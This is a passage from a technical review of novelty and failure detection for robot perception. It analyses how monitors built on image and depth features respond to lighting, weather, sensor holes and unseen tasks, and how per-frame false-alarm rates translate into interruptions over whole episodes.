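Keser and colleagues wanted to detect both kinds of change, so they count every alarm in the table as a success. For a robot that copes with the weather, the last five columns are false-alarm rates and should stay near 5%, but they don't for any of the encoders. With CLIP features, the monitor raised more alarms at night than for real objects on the road. With DINOv2 features, it reacted least to fog and flare, as DINOv2's training on recoloured and blurred images would suggest, but it missed almost half of the real objects and more than two thirds of the painted ones.

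Training can nevertheless make the scores respond more to content and less to appearance. Keser and colleagues fitted the same mixture of Gaussians to features from two ResNet50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other by CLIP's method. With CLIP, the AUROC for real objects rose from 76% to 90%, while the AUROC for dense fog fell from 92% to 85%. Both changes are improvements according to the argument, but the monitor still detects fog, since one that ignored it would have an AUROC of 50%. With a flow instead of the mixture, the AUROC for artificial rain barely differed between the two networks, at 97% and 95%.

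A weak response to weather is useful only if the score still responds to objects. The energy score, computed on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, had AUROCs of 49% to 50% for fog, rain and both kinds of object, which is about chance level. GradNorm, which measures the size of the network's gradients, reached 98% for fog and 99% for rain but only 45% for painted objects, almost the reverse of what the arm's operator wants.

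The object results also have weaknesses. The photographs of real objects show different streets from the reference data, so the change of location may have caused some of the alarms. A generative network painted the other objects into otherwise unchanged street images, but it may have left traces that a flow can detect.

Robot video with separate labels for the two kinds of change is scarcer. Mantegazza and colleagues labelled the anomalies in their recordings as low-level (light, texture, mist) or high-level (content), but they report only one AUROC for each location. In the factory, 2,812 anomalous frames show harmless mist and 365 show the tape across the drone's path. The pooled AUROC of 93% is an average weighted by those counts, so it mostly measures how well the score detects mist. A score that separated the mist perfectly could have reached 93% with an AUROC of only about 40% for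 the tape.

### Benchmarks that count changed appearance as normal

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that researchers had either left images with changed appearance out of their tests or counted them as OOD. They proposed counting such images as normal, so that a detector has to tolerate a change of style and still flag new content. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, applied this design to ImageNet and many more methods.

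The normal test set contains 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50,000 images of the same classes with a different appearance. The latter are 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions; 10,000 images with artificial blur, noise, weather or similar corruption; and 10,000 photographs from a later collection. The unknown classes are either "near", meaning hard to tell from ImageNet classes, or "far", meaning easier to tell apart. The network and the reference data are the same as in the standard test, so any drop in performance comes from the added normal images.

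Most methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC on the near classes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports full-spectrum results for each score and each set of unknown images. The AUROCs below, in per cent, compare the averages of these results by group with OpenOOD's standard results for the same ResNet50.

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
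|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 73.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 51.8 | 90.2 | 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 46.0 | 74.3 | 67.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 62.1 | 86.4 | 73.3 |

The energy and nearest-neighbour scores each lost 19 points on the near classes. The plain Mahalanobis score lost only 9, but it started close to chance. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unknown images, the average false-alarm rate per image was 67% for nearest neighbours, 69% for energy and 81% for the Mahalanobis score.

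These averages hide how badly the scores handle the shifted images, because nearly half of the normal set is still ordinary photographs. The full-spectrum AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups of normal images, weighted by their size. For nearest neighbours on the near classes,

51.8 = 0.474 × 71.1 + 0.526 × A,

so the AUROC for the shifted images alone, A, is about 34%. The same calculation gives 38% for the Mahalanobis score, 39% for energy and 49% for the relative Mahalanobis score. In about two out of three pairs, then, the nearest-neighbour score rated a familiar object with a changed appearance as more novel than an unknown object in an ordinary photograph. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found the same order with other data. Every detector it tested responded to artificial corruptions, and corrupted images of known classes looked less normal to the detectors than clean images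 of new ones.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a test in which all the normal images had a changed appearance and none of the unknown ones did. The energy score reached an AUROC of 59.4%, higher than the 39% above, but on different images. The paper's own method, which checks whether the parts of an object fit together, reached 79.6% but processes about one image per second. A faster version that runs at 85 images per second reached 68.3%, within a point of the best existing method in the comparison.

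Some alarms on shifted images would be useful. OpenOOD's network classifies 76.2% of the ordinary images correctly and 54.4% of the full-spectrum set, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images. An alarm on a shifted image would therefore warn of a real mistake more often than not. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for this reason that detectors should flag changes in appearance. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a compromise, called failure detection, that counts a shifted image as normal only if the network classifies it correctly.

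Keser and colleagues' driving data give some support for flagging. When they kept only the 25% of Indian street scenes most similar to Cityscapes, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. That is a modest gain for a filter that rejects three in four images. For the arm, the full-spectrum rule is appropriate under a lamp that still lets the policy clear the table, but not in a room too dark to see the cups.

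### When the new lamp also lights the glass

OpenOOD changes the appearance of the normal images only, but the new lamp lights everything in a robot's camera view, including the glass. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes the same criticism and proposes a benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, in which normal and unknown images undergo the same changes.

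In a large test of this kind, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*) applied 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest of five strengths, to both normal and unknown images. The distance scores still took their reference data from clean training images. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five sets of unknown images.

| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
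|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 85.5 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 64.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9 | 37.8 | 81.2 | 65.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6 | 26.3 | 70.0 | 59.2 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 90.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 63.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0 | 50.7 | 82.5 | 64.7 |

On ImageNet, the plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores fell far below chance, so corrupted images of known classes lay farther from the reference data than corrupted images of unknown classes. The energy score, which uses no stored reference data, lost only 9 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that stored statistics can become misleading when appearance changes. The CIFAR-100 results were less extreme, with all five scores losing 11 to 18 points. The CIFAR-100 network was trained on artificially altered images, which may have protected its features, but the two networks also differ in size and design.

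The problem also persisted with CLIP, where a score that compares each image with written class names fell from an AUROC of 96.4% on clean images to 81.4% on corrupted ones.

The same study also shows that the argument against a single score applies to distances from a fixed reference, not to every possible score. The researchers used the true labels to compute the average feature vectors of the normal and unknown images under each corruption. When they scored each image by its position relative to these two averages, the AUROC stayed high with and without corruption. The features still contained the information needed to tell normal images from unknown ones, but distance from clean reference data did not capture it.

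### Changed tasks

A robot can also receive a new instruction involving objects it has not handled before. This semantic shift changes the correct behaviour too. *SAFE: Multitask Failure Detection for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which is unrelated to the object-detection method of the same name, tested several scores on the internal features of VLAs performing such unseen tasks. It treats failed rollouts as positives and successful ones as normal, however unfamiliar they look.

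The distance baselines are not pure novelty scores. They store features from successful rollouts, E_succ, and from failed ones, E_fail, and score the current feature vector e_t by

s_t = d(e_t, E_succ) − d(e_t, E_fail).

A frame whose feature vector is 2 units from the successes and 8 from the failures scores 2 − 8 = −6. If a new task moves the vector far from both sets, the distances might be 20 and 21, giving a score of −1. A pure novelty score, which uses only the distance to the successes, would rise from 2 to 20. With one nearest neighbour, the difference between the two distances can never exceed the largest distance between a stored failure and its closest stored success, no matter how strange the frame is.

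One set of experiments ran a reproduction of the VLA π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot recordings. Two robots each had four tasks, with 100 rollouts per task. The researchers held out one task per robot as unseen and repeated this with three splits. On a real Franka arm, they ran π0-FAST, a related VLA, on 13 tasks such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They held out three tasks and used five splits. In both settings, all rollouts of a task had the same length, so a score could not benefit from failures lasting longer.

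The table gives the per-rollout AUROC in per cent, with the standard deviation after ±. The last row is the paper's own detector, a small network trained on labelled successes and failures.

| Score | SimplerEnv, seen | SimplerEnv, unseen | Franka, seen | Franka, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 88.4 ± 2.8 | 52.8 ± 32.0 | 75.5 ± 4.1 | 53.9 ± 5.1 |
| Nearest neighbour, Euclidean | 89.7 ± 3.1 | 68.4 ± 9.2 | 80.4 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 4.8 |
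| Nearest neighbour, cosine | 90.2 ± 4.1 | 71.3 ± 12.0 | 80.2 ± 5.1 | 59.5 ± 5.8 |
| Random network distillation | 85.1 ± 4.0 | 65.9 ± 6.5 | 62.0 ± 5.4 | 45.8 ± 5.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 89.5 ± 4.5 | 84.8 ± 8.1 | 86.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 5.9 |

The Mahalanobis score fell from 88.4% to 52.8%, which is near chance on average, but the standard deviation of 32 points means that the result varied widely with the task held out. At least one result must have been well below 50%, with successes scoring higher than failures. The subtraction may explain this. Suppose that a feature has the same mean among the successes and the failures, but a standard deviation of 1 among the successes and 2 among the failures. A new task that shifts the feature by 10 gives Mahalanobis distances of 10 from the successes and 5 from the failures, so the score rises by 5 whether or not the robot is failing. If the standard deviations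 are swapped, the score falls by 5.

The Franka results are worse but more consistent across splits. Every score lost at least 12 points on unseen tasks, and the learned detector reached only 64.2%. The paper suggests that failures on such varied tasks share no pattern. The losses were smaller on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The Mahalanobis score fell from 93.6% to 83.8% with π0-FAST and from 77.1% to 74.3% with π0. With OpenVLA, another VLA, the cosine score did slightly better on unseen tasks than on seen ones.

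The alarm threshold was also less reliable on new tasks. The researchers set it using conformal prediction on successful rollouts of seen tasks. In three of the five benchmarks, the learned detector raised false alarms in a larger share of successful rollouts of unseen tasks than the chosen limit allowed.

### Making a monitor tolerate new lighting

The simplest way to make the score less sensitive to lighting is to record the reference data under several lamps. In the earlier two-feature example, a shift of 2 in the light feature scored 4. If recordings under different lamps raise that feature's standard deviation from 0.5 to 2, the same shift scores 1. The score of an unknown object that mainly changes the light feature also falls by about a factor of four, which makes the object harder to detect. A nearest-neighbour monitor also needs examples of each lamp at each stage of the task, because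 it does not learn a general tolerance for lighting changes.

The evidence for this reply is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on altered images and left the scoring unchanged. On near classes, AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each image, raised the full-spectrum AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1% for the softmax probability and from 61.2% to 69.7% for SHE, a score that compares features with stored class patterns. On far classes, SHE stayed at 83% with AugMix, and several other kinds of alteration lowered its score. These results support varying the encoder's training images, but the study did not test varied reference data for a robot monitor.

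A developer can instead remove the lamp's effect from the features. Recording the same scene under two lamps gives the direction u in which the light moves the vector, and subtracting (u·z)u from each vector z removes its component along u. In the example where the lamp's displacement is a = (3, 0) and the glass's is c = (−3, 2), this reduces the lamp's displacement to 0 and leaves the glass with a displacement of 2, with or without the new lamp. The method fails if the glass moves the vector only along u, or if different lamps move it in many directions.

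Yang and colleagues remove appearance by comparing two probabilities. One comes from high-level features, which reflect both content s and style c, and the other from simple image statistics that reflect only style. If content and style are independent, then

log p(s, c) − log p(c) = log p(s),

and a new lamp lowers both terms on the left equally. In a real kitchen they are not fully independent, since a glass also changes the colours and reflections in the image. The relative Mahalanobis score makes a similar subtraction. It had the highest full-spectrum AUROC on near classes of the five scores compared above, but it still lost 15 points there and fell to chance when Lee and colleagues corrupted all the ImageNet images.

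DART, a method from Lee and colleagues, adapts to changes in appearance while the system runs. It keeps one average vector for normal images and one for unknown images, and scores a new image by its relative distance to the two. After each batch, DART splits the images into two groups by score and moves each average towards its group. If a new lamp changes how the images look, both averages shift with them. On the corrupted ImageNet data, DART reached an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for the next best method. On CIFAR-100 it reached 77.7%, behind another adaptive method at 83.6%. Its AUROC on ImageNet fell to 68.1% when five kinds of unknown image appeared together.

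Half of the images in the main tests were unknown, but a robot arm may clear tables for days without encountering an unknown object. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when 1% of images are unknown, if the averages have settled first. But DART divides every batch in two even if it contains nothing unknown, so on robot video the second average could come to represent an ordinary stage of the task, such as when the gripper is over the tray.

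The remaining option is to run two monitors. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats content and appearance separately, with a detector for each. One would flag a bicycle the system has never seen, and the other would flag nightfall, when familiar objects become harder to recognise. A robot could then respond differently to each, such as by stopping for an unknown object and slowing down in poor light. But the content monitor still has to ignore the lamp, so a second monitor does not remove the original difficulty.

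The developer also needs a rule for which changes belong to which monitor. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) assigns coarse image structure to content and fine detail to appearance. That suits noise and blur, but a warmer lamp tints the whole image evenly. Because an even tint is the coarsest possible change, the rule would assign it to the content monitor even though only the appearance has changed. GradNorm is a candidate for the appearance monitor because, on driving images, it detected fog and rain almost perfectly and missed the painted objects. However, it also had an AUROC of 80% for real objects on the road, so an alarm would not prove that only the weather had changed.

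## Depth images and combined colour-and-depth features

A warmer lamp changes the colour of every pixel in the table-clearing scene but not the distance from the camera to the cups. A novelty score computed from depth images, which record only distances, could therefore be unaffected by the lamp and still respond to an object with an unfamiliar shape. But depth cameras also make errors, some of which look like new objects.

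### What a depth camera measures

An RGB-D camera records colour and depth together. Each pixel of a depth frame holds the distance to the surface it shows. A pixel without a measurement, called a hole, usually holds the value 0. Software can convert the valid pixels into a point cloud.

A stereo camera has two lenses a distance B apart. It finds the same surface point in both images and measures how far the point shifts between them, δ pixels. With focal length f, also in pixels, the depth is

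Z = fB/δ.

An error Δδ in the shift causes a depth error of about Z²Δδ/(fB), so the error grows with the square of the distance. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) measured this on a stereo camera mounted on a robot's wrist. The noise was 0.17 mm at 12.5 cm and 2.71 mm at five times that distance. The fitted exponent was 1.79, close to the 2 that the formula predicts.

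Stereo matching fails, leaving holes in the depth image, where the two camera images contain nothing reliable to match. A plain white plate has no texture, a shiny bowl shows each lens a different reflection, and a drinking glass shows whatever is behind it. Glare can hide the texture of any surface. Objects closer than the camera's minimum distance, about 7 cm for the wrist camera, also produce holes.

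A depth camera can have low noise but many holes, or the reverse. At the working distances of their simulated robot, Rasool and colleagues' measurements imply noise of 0.19 mm and 16.4% holes for the wrist camera. For a second camera that views the whole scene, they imply noise of 2.86 mm but only 2.1% holes.

A time-of-flight camera emits light and measures how long it takes to return, so it does not need surfaces to have texture. But dark surfaces return too little light, and strong sunlight can overwhelm the signal. Shiny surfaces may send the light back by a longer route, which makes them seem farther away. Glass lets most of the light through, so the camera may report the distance to the table behind it.

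Many of these cameras vary the brightness of their light f_m times a second and measure the delay of the returning wave. They cannot distinguish distances that differ by c/(2f_m), where c is the speed of light. At 100 million cycles a second, that difference is 1.5 metres, so a wall 1.8 metres away can appear at 0.3 metres unless the camera combines measurements at several frequencies.

### Why missing pixels can look like novelty

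If an 8 × 8 pixel patch shows bare table at a depth of 0.60 metres, but 10 of its 64 pixels are holes with the value 0, the average depth falls to 0.60 × 54/64 = 0.51 metres. A patch showing the flat top of a 9 cm high box on the same table has the same average. An encoder can also use the pattern of the pixels, but a hole then adds a sharp edge that the bare table does not have.

Holes also appear and disappear during normal operation. In Rasool and colleagues' recordings, the wrist camera's share of missing pixels ranged from 3.4% to 22.1% depending on distance. A monitor with reference frames from only part of the arm's movement could raise an alarm just because the arm moved closer to the table. Sunlight or a shinier set of plates could have the same effect, so using depth does not fully protect a monitor from changes in appearance.

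A developer can add a validity mask (a second channel that marks which pixels hold real measurements) or fill each hole from the nearest valid pixel. Filling removes many false alarms, but if the unknown glass appears only as a hole, filling replaces the hole with the distance to the surrounding table. Keeping the share of holes in each patch as a separate feature preserves this evidence of the glass.

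Whether an alarm about holes in the depth image is useful depends on how much the policy relies on depth. Rasool and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that picked up a cube using colour and depth. For policies trained on depth without holes, removing 2% of the depth pixels at deployment lowered the success rate by 11 to 28 percentage points, depending on the image encoder. When the share of missing pixels matched that of the real wrist camera, the policy with a DINOv2 encoder did 14 points worse than one that had never used depth. Raising the noise to 20 times its measured level changed the success rate by at most about one point.

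Policies trained on depth images with the camera's usual proportion of missing pixels learned to ignore depth almost entirely. Replacing their depth input with depth from a different scene lowered their success rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. For such a policy, correctly detecting unusual depth is therefore of little use in predicting whether the robot will fail.

### How depth reaches an encoder

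The simplest method is to give the encoder the distances as one extra channel, but how they are scaled matters. Suppose the developer rescales each frame so that its nearest point becomes 0 and its farthest becomes 1. In a view from 0.4 to 0.8 metres, a cup at 0.6 metres gets the value 0.5. If someone opens a door behind the table and the farthest point moves to 2.4 metres, the same cup gets 0.1, and every other pixel on the table changes too, although nothing on it has moved.

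A fixed scale avoids this problem but can lose detail. Spreading 0 to 10 metres over the 256 levels of an ordinary image channel gives steps of 3.9 cm, too coarse to show a plate. A range of 0 to 2 metres gives steps of about 8 mm.

A second method uses the direction of gravity, which helps when the camera tilts. Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, convert a pixel at image position (u, v) with depth d into a 3D point:

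p = R K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)ᵀ d.

K⁻¹ converts the pixel position into a viewing direction, and R corrects for the robot's tilt. The encoder receives the horizontal distance √(p_x² + p_y²) and the height p_z relative to the camera. If a walking robot pitches forward, the raw depth of the floor changes across the image, but the floor's height stays almost the same.

Wellhausen and colleagues also compute surface normals, the directions perpendicular to each small piece of surface, and split them into horizontal and vertical parts. A level floor gives (0, 1) and an upright wall gives (1, 0), whatever their colour or distance.

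A third method turns depth into a three-channel picture for an encoder trained on photographs. The developer can copy the distances into all three channels or map them to colours. Another common method, called HHA, fills the channels with disparity, height above the ground and the angle between the surface and gravity. Depth pictures consist mostly of smooth ramps, sharp outlines and holes, whereas the encoder learned from photographs full of texture and shading. Using depth pictures as reference data does not fix this mismatch, because the encoder may still map a normal and an abnormal shape to nearly the same vector.

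Even joint training on colour and depth does not guarantee useful features. Koch and Krüger (2025), in *Vanishing Depth*, tested Omnivore, an encoder that accepts both, on labelling the regions of indoor images. Adding depth lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 46.5% to 40.9%.

Their own method leaves a colour encoder such as DINOv2 unchanged and adds a second encoder for depth, which starts from the colour encoder's weights and learns to restore depth pixels deleted during training. With DINOv2, this raised the overlap on the same images from 53.8% to 56.1%. On a benchmark of object positions and orientations, the accuracy score rose from 70.6 to 84.1.

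The method represents each distance as a set of sine and cosine values. With only 0.05% of the depth pixels in an indoor image, it restored the rest with an error of 135 mm, compared with 1,572 mm for a version that used ordinary normalised distances. Koch and Krüger did not compute novelty scores, but features that depend so heavily on the number of valid pixels would probably make a monitor sensitive to missing pixels too.

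### Safe and unsafe ground for a walking robot

Wellhausen and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of colour and depth for novelty detection. An operator drove a four-legged ANYmal robot through a park, a forest and farmland for about 2.5 hours. The researchers projected the robot's footholds back into the camera images and cut out 10,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels around them. They trained the detectors only on these patches, which showed ground that the robot had walked on safely.

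The test took place at a search-and-rescue training site, with a different model of RGB-D camera. Each test run supplied about 500 safe patches from footholds and 500 unsafe patches the researchers labelled by hand. The table shows AUROCs in per cent for a test run in direct sunlight, averaged over ten training runs. The autoencoder reconstructs the input images, while the flow works on features from a small image encoder.

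| Input | Autoencoder | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 39.0 | 64.3 |
| Depth | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Colour and depth | 63.9 | 84.6 |
| Colour and surface angle | 67.8 | 87.7 |
| Colour and normals | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Depth and normals | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| Colour, depth and normals | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Colour, gravity-aligned depth and normals | 94.5 | 95.1 |

With colour alone, the autoencoder did worse than chance, rating the unsafe patch as more normal than the safe one in 61% of pairs. Wellhausen and colleagues point out that concrete walls and asphalt, both common in their data, have very similar textures. This explains why the score could not separate the two, but not why it tended to rank unsafe patches as more normal. It probably did so because smooth concrete, like the plain board in the earlier example, is easier to reconstruct than grass or gravel.

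Adding colour to depth improved the flow's results but lowered the autoencoder's AUROC from 76% to 64%. This contradicts the paper's statement that colour improved every combination of geometric inputs. The autoencoder adds up squared errors over all channels, so errors on harmless colour texture can outweigh a clear error in depth.

The surface angle and the normals show how much the encoding matters. For a normal of length 1, the angle determines the horizontal and vertical parts, so the two inputs contain the same information. Yet the autoencoder reached 68% using colour and the angle, and 93% using colour and the normals.

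#### What an AUROC of 85% can hide

Wellhausen and colleagues treat safe ground as the positive class, because a robot that mistakes unsafe ground for safe ground could fall. This reverses the convention in which an alarm is the positive outcome. The reversal changes the meaning of the other rates but leaves the AUROC the same, since a correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered whichever class is called positive.

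The paper reports a TPR of 43% at a false-positive rate of 5% in sunlight. The context suggests that this result belongs to the flow on colour and raw depth, which has an AUROC of 84.6%. When the detector accepts 5% of the unsafe patches, it accepts only 43% of the safe ones. If alarms are counted as positives instead, the TPR is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 57% per patch. The counts for 500 safe and 500 unsafe patches are as follows.

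| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Safe patches | 215 | 285 |
| Unsafe patches | 25 | 475 |

On terrain where 5% of patches are unsafe, only about 8% of the rejected patches would be unsafe. A robot that avoided every rejected patch would avoid more than half of the ground it could safely walk on.

Nothing unusual about the detector is needed to explain this. If the scores of safe and unsafe patches follow Gaussians with the same spread, an AUROC of A puts their means √2 Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations apart, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The false-alarm rate at a TPR of 95% is then

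1 − Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(A) − 1.645).

For A = 84.6% this gives 58%, almost exactly the measured rate. For the best detector, with an AUROC of 95.1%, it gives about 24%, which would mean rejecting about one safe patch in four. This is only an estimate, because the paper reports no such rate for that detector.

#### Rain, wet ground, twilight and fire

Wellhausen and colleagues also drove the robot along the same general path in rain, on wet ground, at twilight and past a controlled fire. For these tests they used the flow on colour and raw depth and cut the original training set to 500 patches. They then added 500 patches at a time from runs in sun, rain and twilight, and tested on a separate run in each condition. They had only one run on wet ground and one with fire, so they used both only for testing.

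The paper presents the results as curves rather than rates. Performance improved in every condition as the training set grew, most in rain. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector accepted many more safe patches in every condition except fire. Patches from rain and twilight helped more than those from sunny runs, even when the test was in sunlight.

Wellhausen and colleagues conclude that varied training data are crucial. But the added patches also came from the same site and camera as the test data, while the original patches came from other places and a different camera. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on that site or camera rather than on that weather.

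The detector recognised the fire without having trained on any. It also flagged bright reflections and tall vegetation; the only grass in its training data was short. Wellhausen and colleagues note elsewhere that tall grass is traversable, so even with depth added, the detector still treated harmless but unfamiliar things as dangerous.

### Recent robots with depth cameras

Work from 2025 and 2026 more often uses depth to help a robot keep going than to evaluate novelty scores. According to *DAWN* (2026), most depth-based walking policies train on clean depth and rely on filters to remove noise at deployment. A monitor for such a robot needs reference frames from the real camera, passed through the same filters, or it may flag ordinary sensor errors.

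Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged robot to stop using its depth camera when the images become unreliable. One network estimates terrain features from depth, along with a log-variance ℓ for each feature. If e is the error of the estimate, the training loss for one feature is

½ (e² exp(−ℓ) + ℓ),

which is lowest when exp(ℓ) = e². The network therefore learns to predict its own squared error. A second network, the gate, uses these predictions to decide whether the policy should receive the depth features. The gate learned from labelled examples of corrupted images, so it is not a pure novelty score.

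In simulation with strong corruption, the complete system crossed 95% to 100% of the test segments, depending on the terrain. A version without the gate or the variance estimate still crossed 73% to 96%, because it too had been trained to walk without vision. A version without that training crossed none. Detection helped, but most of the benefit came from training the robot to walk safely without vision.

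The variance also rose on clean images when the robot jumped over a gap, because the edge it needed to see had left the camera's view. A threshold on the variance alone could therefore raise an alarm during a normal jump.

*Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) monitors a robot arm by comparing each observation with a prediction. An encoder turns the point cloud and the robot's pose into 128 features, and a second network predicts the next features from recent observations and planned actions. The score is the squared distance between the predicted and observed features. If someone moves an object during the task, the score jumps. An unfamiliar glass that is on the table from the start might cause no jump, because the network may correctly predict that it will stay there.

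On a real arm with displaced objects, the system succeeded in 83.3% of trials, compared with 3.3% without the predictions. These rates do not isolate the alarm's accuracy, because the system also locates the moved object and corrects the arm's path.

### Evidence from scanned objects and factory parts

Goodge, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SODA*, tested standard scores on point clouds. They used computer-designed models of known objects as reference data and real scans as test data, and ran two tests with different sets of known classes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent and, after the slash, the share of unknown objects accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones, assuming the usual convention for these scores.

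| Score | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, separately trained network | 81.9 / 77.5 | 67.7 / 87.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.8 / 89.7 | 65.3 / 83.3 |
| Nearest stored patches | 85.8 / 54.4 | 71.6 / 74.1 |
| SODA | 93.3 / 33.3 | 87.7 / 47.4 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per object, the Mahalanobis score missed more than four in five unknown objects. Part of the difficulty was the change from clean models to real scans, which have noise and missing surfaces. The encoder's accuracy at naming familiar objects fell from 94% on models to 74% on scans. A robot monitor that takes its reference data from a simulator would face a similar change.

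SODA improves the scores by averaging them over similar objects in the test set. A robot would have to average over past frames, and the recent ones are often near-duplicates that share the same error.

Researchers in factory inspection combine colour and 3D features more directly. *G2SF-MIAD* (2025) uses DINO for colour and a separate encoder for point clouds, and stores both sets of features for a nearest-neighbour search. Each image yields 56 × 56 positions, each with 768 colour and 1,152 shape features, or about 24 MB per image at four bytes per number. Keeping a tenth of these features, as the method does, would require about 72 GB for the 30,000 frames in the earlier table-clearing example.

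*Cross-Modal Mapping and Dual-Branch Reconstruction for 2D-3D Multimodal Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces the stored features with a model that learns how colour and 3D features correspond on normal parts. On a robot, such a model might flag a glass that is visible in colour but missing from the depth image. However, factory parts appear under controlled conditions, so good results on them are little evidence of a low false-alarm rate in a kitchen.

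There is little evidence from robots. In Agia and colleagues' box-folding task, the Mahalanobis score on point-cloud features raised an alarm in every episode with new box sizes, whether or not the robot succeeded. No robot study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a novelty score on DINOv2-type features of depth images. *Watch Your STEPP* (Ægidius, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2 with a reconstruction score on a walking robot, but the features come from colour images.

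A developer using both colour and depth must also choose whether to combine them before or after scoring. Suppose a monitor joins 768 colour features and 32 depth features into one vector. If the features are all independent and Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal frame averages 800, with a standard deviation of 40. An unfamiliar shape that adds 50 to the depth part raises the total by only 1.25 standard deviations. If the depth features are scored separately, their squared distance averages 32 with a standard deviation of 8, so the same increase is more than six standard deviations.

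Separate scores make such a shape much easier to detect, but either score can raise a false alarm. If each score has a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame and their errors are independent, 9.75% of normal frames will trigger at least one false alarm.

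## From a score per frame to an alarm: thresholds and time windows

False alarms also add up over time. A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means 360 flagged normal frames an hour. A 30-second episode has 300 frames. If false alarms occurred independently from frame to frame, the chance of at least one in an episode would be

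1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

To bring this chance down to 5%, the developer would need a rate per frame of 0.017%, or about one frame in 5,850.

Real frames are not independent, since a shadow that raises the score in one frame usually raises it in the next few. Flagged frames therefore come in bursts, and the robot stops less often than calculated. The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, describes this clustering. In a long sequence whose statistics stay constant, crossings of a high threshold come in bursts of average length 1/θ, a result that *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) credits to Leadbetter (1983). The highest of n scores then behaves like the highest of θn independent scores, according to *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020). A developer can estimate θ by dividing the number of bursts by the number of flagged frames.

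The table applies this to the 300-frame episode, always with 1% of frames flagged.

| Average burst | θ | Equivalent independent frames | Episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 10 frames (1 second) | 0.1 | 30 | 26% |
| 30 frames (3 seconds) | 0.033 | 10 | 10% |

Frame statistics change during a robot episode as it moves through its stages, and every episode goes through the same stages. If the camera shakes at the end of every 300-frame episode and pushes three frames over the threshold, only 1% of frames are flagged, but every episode has a false alarm. If the same number of flagged frames instead fill a few whole episodes, only 1% of episodes have a false alarm. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame can therefore mean a rate anywhere from 1% to 100% per episode.

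### An accurate probe that warns too often

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, measured how often a seemingly accurate monitor interrupts a robot. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the activations of one OpenVLA layer, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The probes are supervised classifiers trained on labelled failures, not novelty scores. All tests ran in simulation, on five LIBERO-10 tasks.

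In failed episodes where a black rectangle hid part of the image, the best probe distinguished steps just before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 97.2%. The test episodes started from the same simulated states as the training episodes, so this figure may be too high. In failed episodes with a shifted camera image, the AUROC was 68.9%.

Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 100 episodes with unaltered images. A warning began after two consecutive scores crossed the threshold and lasted three steps, during which a dummy action replaced the policy's own. No new warning could start for the next five steps. Even so, the best probe started an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered episode, and the other five monitors started between 3.97 and 6.05. The best probe's warnings seem much less disruptive when measured by the share of steps they covered,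 which was only 2.63%.

These figures imply about 380 steps per episode. If 5% of steps crossed the threshold independently, two crossings in a row would start only about 0.9 times per episode. The measured number is almost four times as high, because a step that follows a crossing is much more likely to be a crossing itself. Requiring two crossings therefore removes fewer alarms than it would if crossings were independent.

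Some of the 3.32 warnings may have been correct, since only 57 of the 100 unaltered episodes succeeded. The researchers also set the threshold on these same episodes, so the count does not show how the monitor would behave on new ones. The paper reports 43 failures in the unaltered episodes but none in 100 episodes with altered colours, which is hard to explain.

### Adding scores over a window

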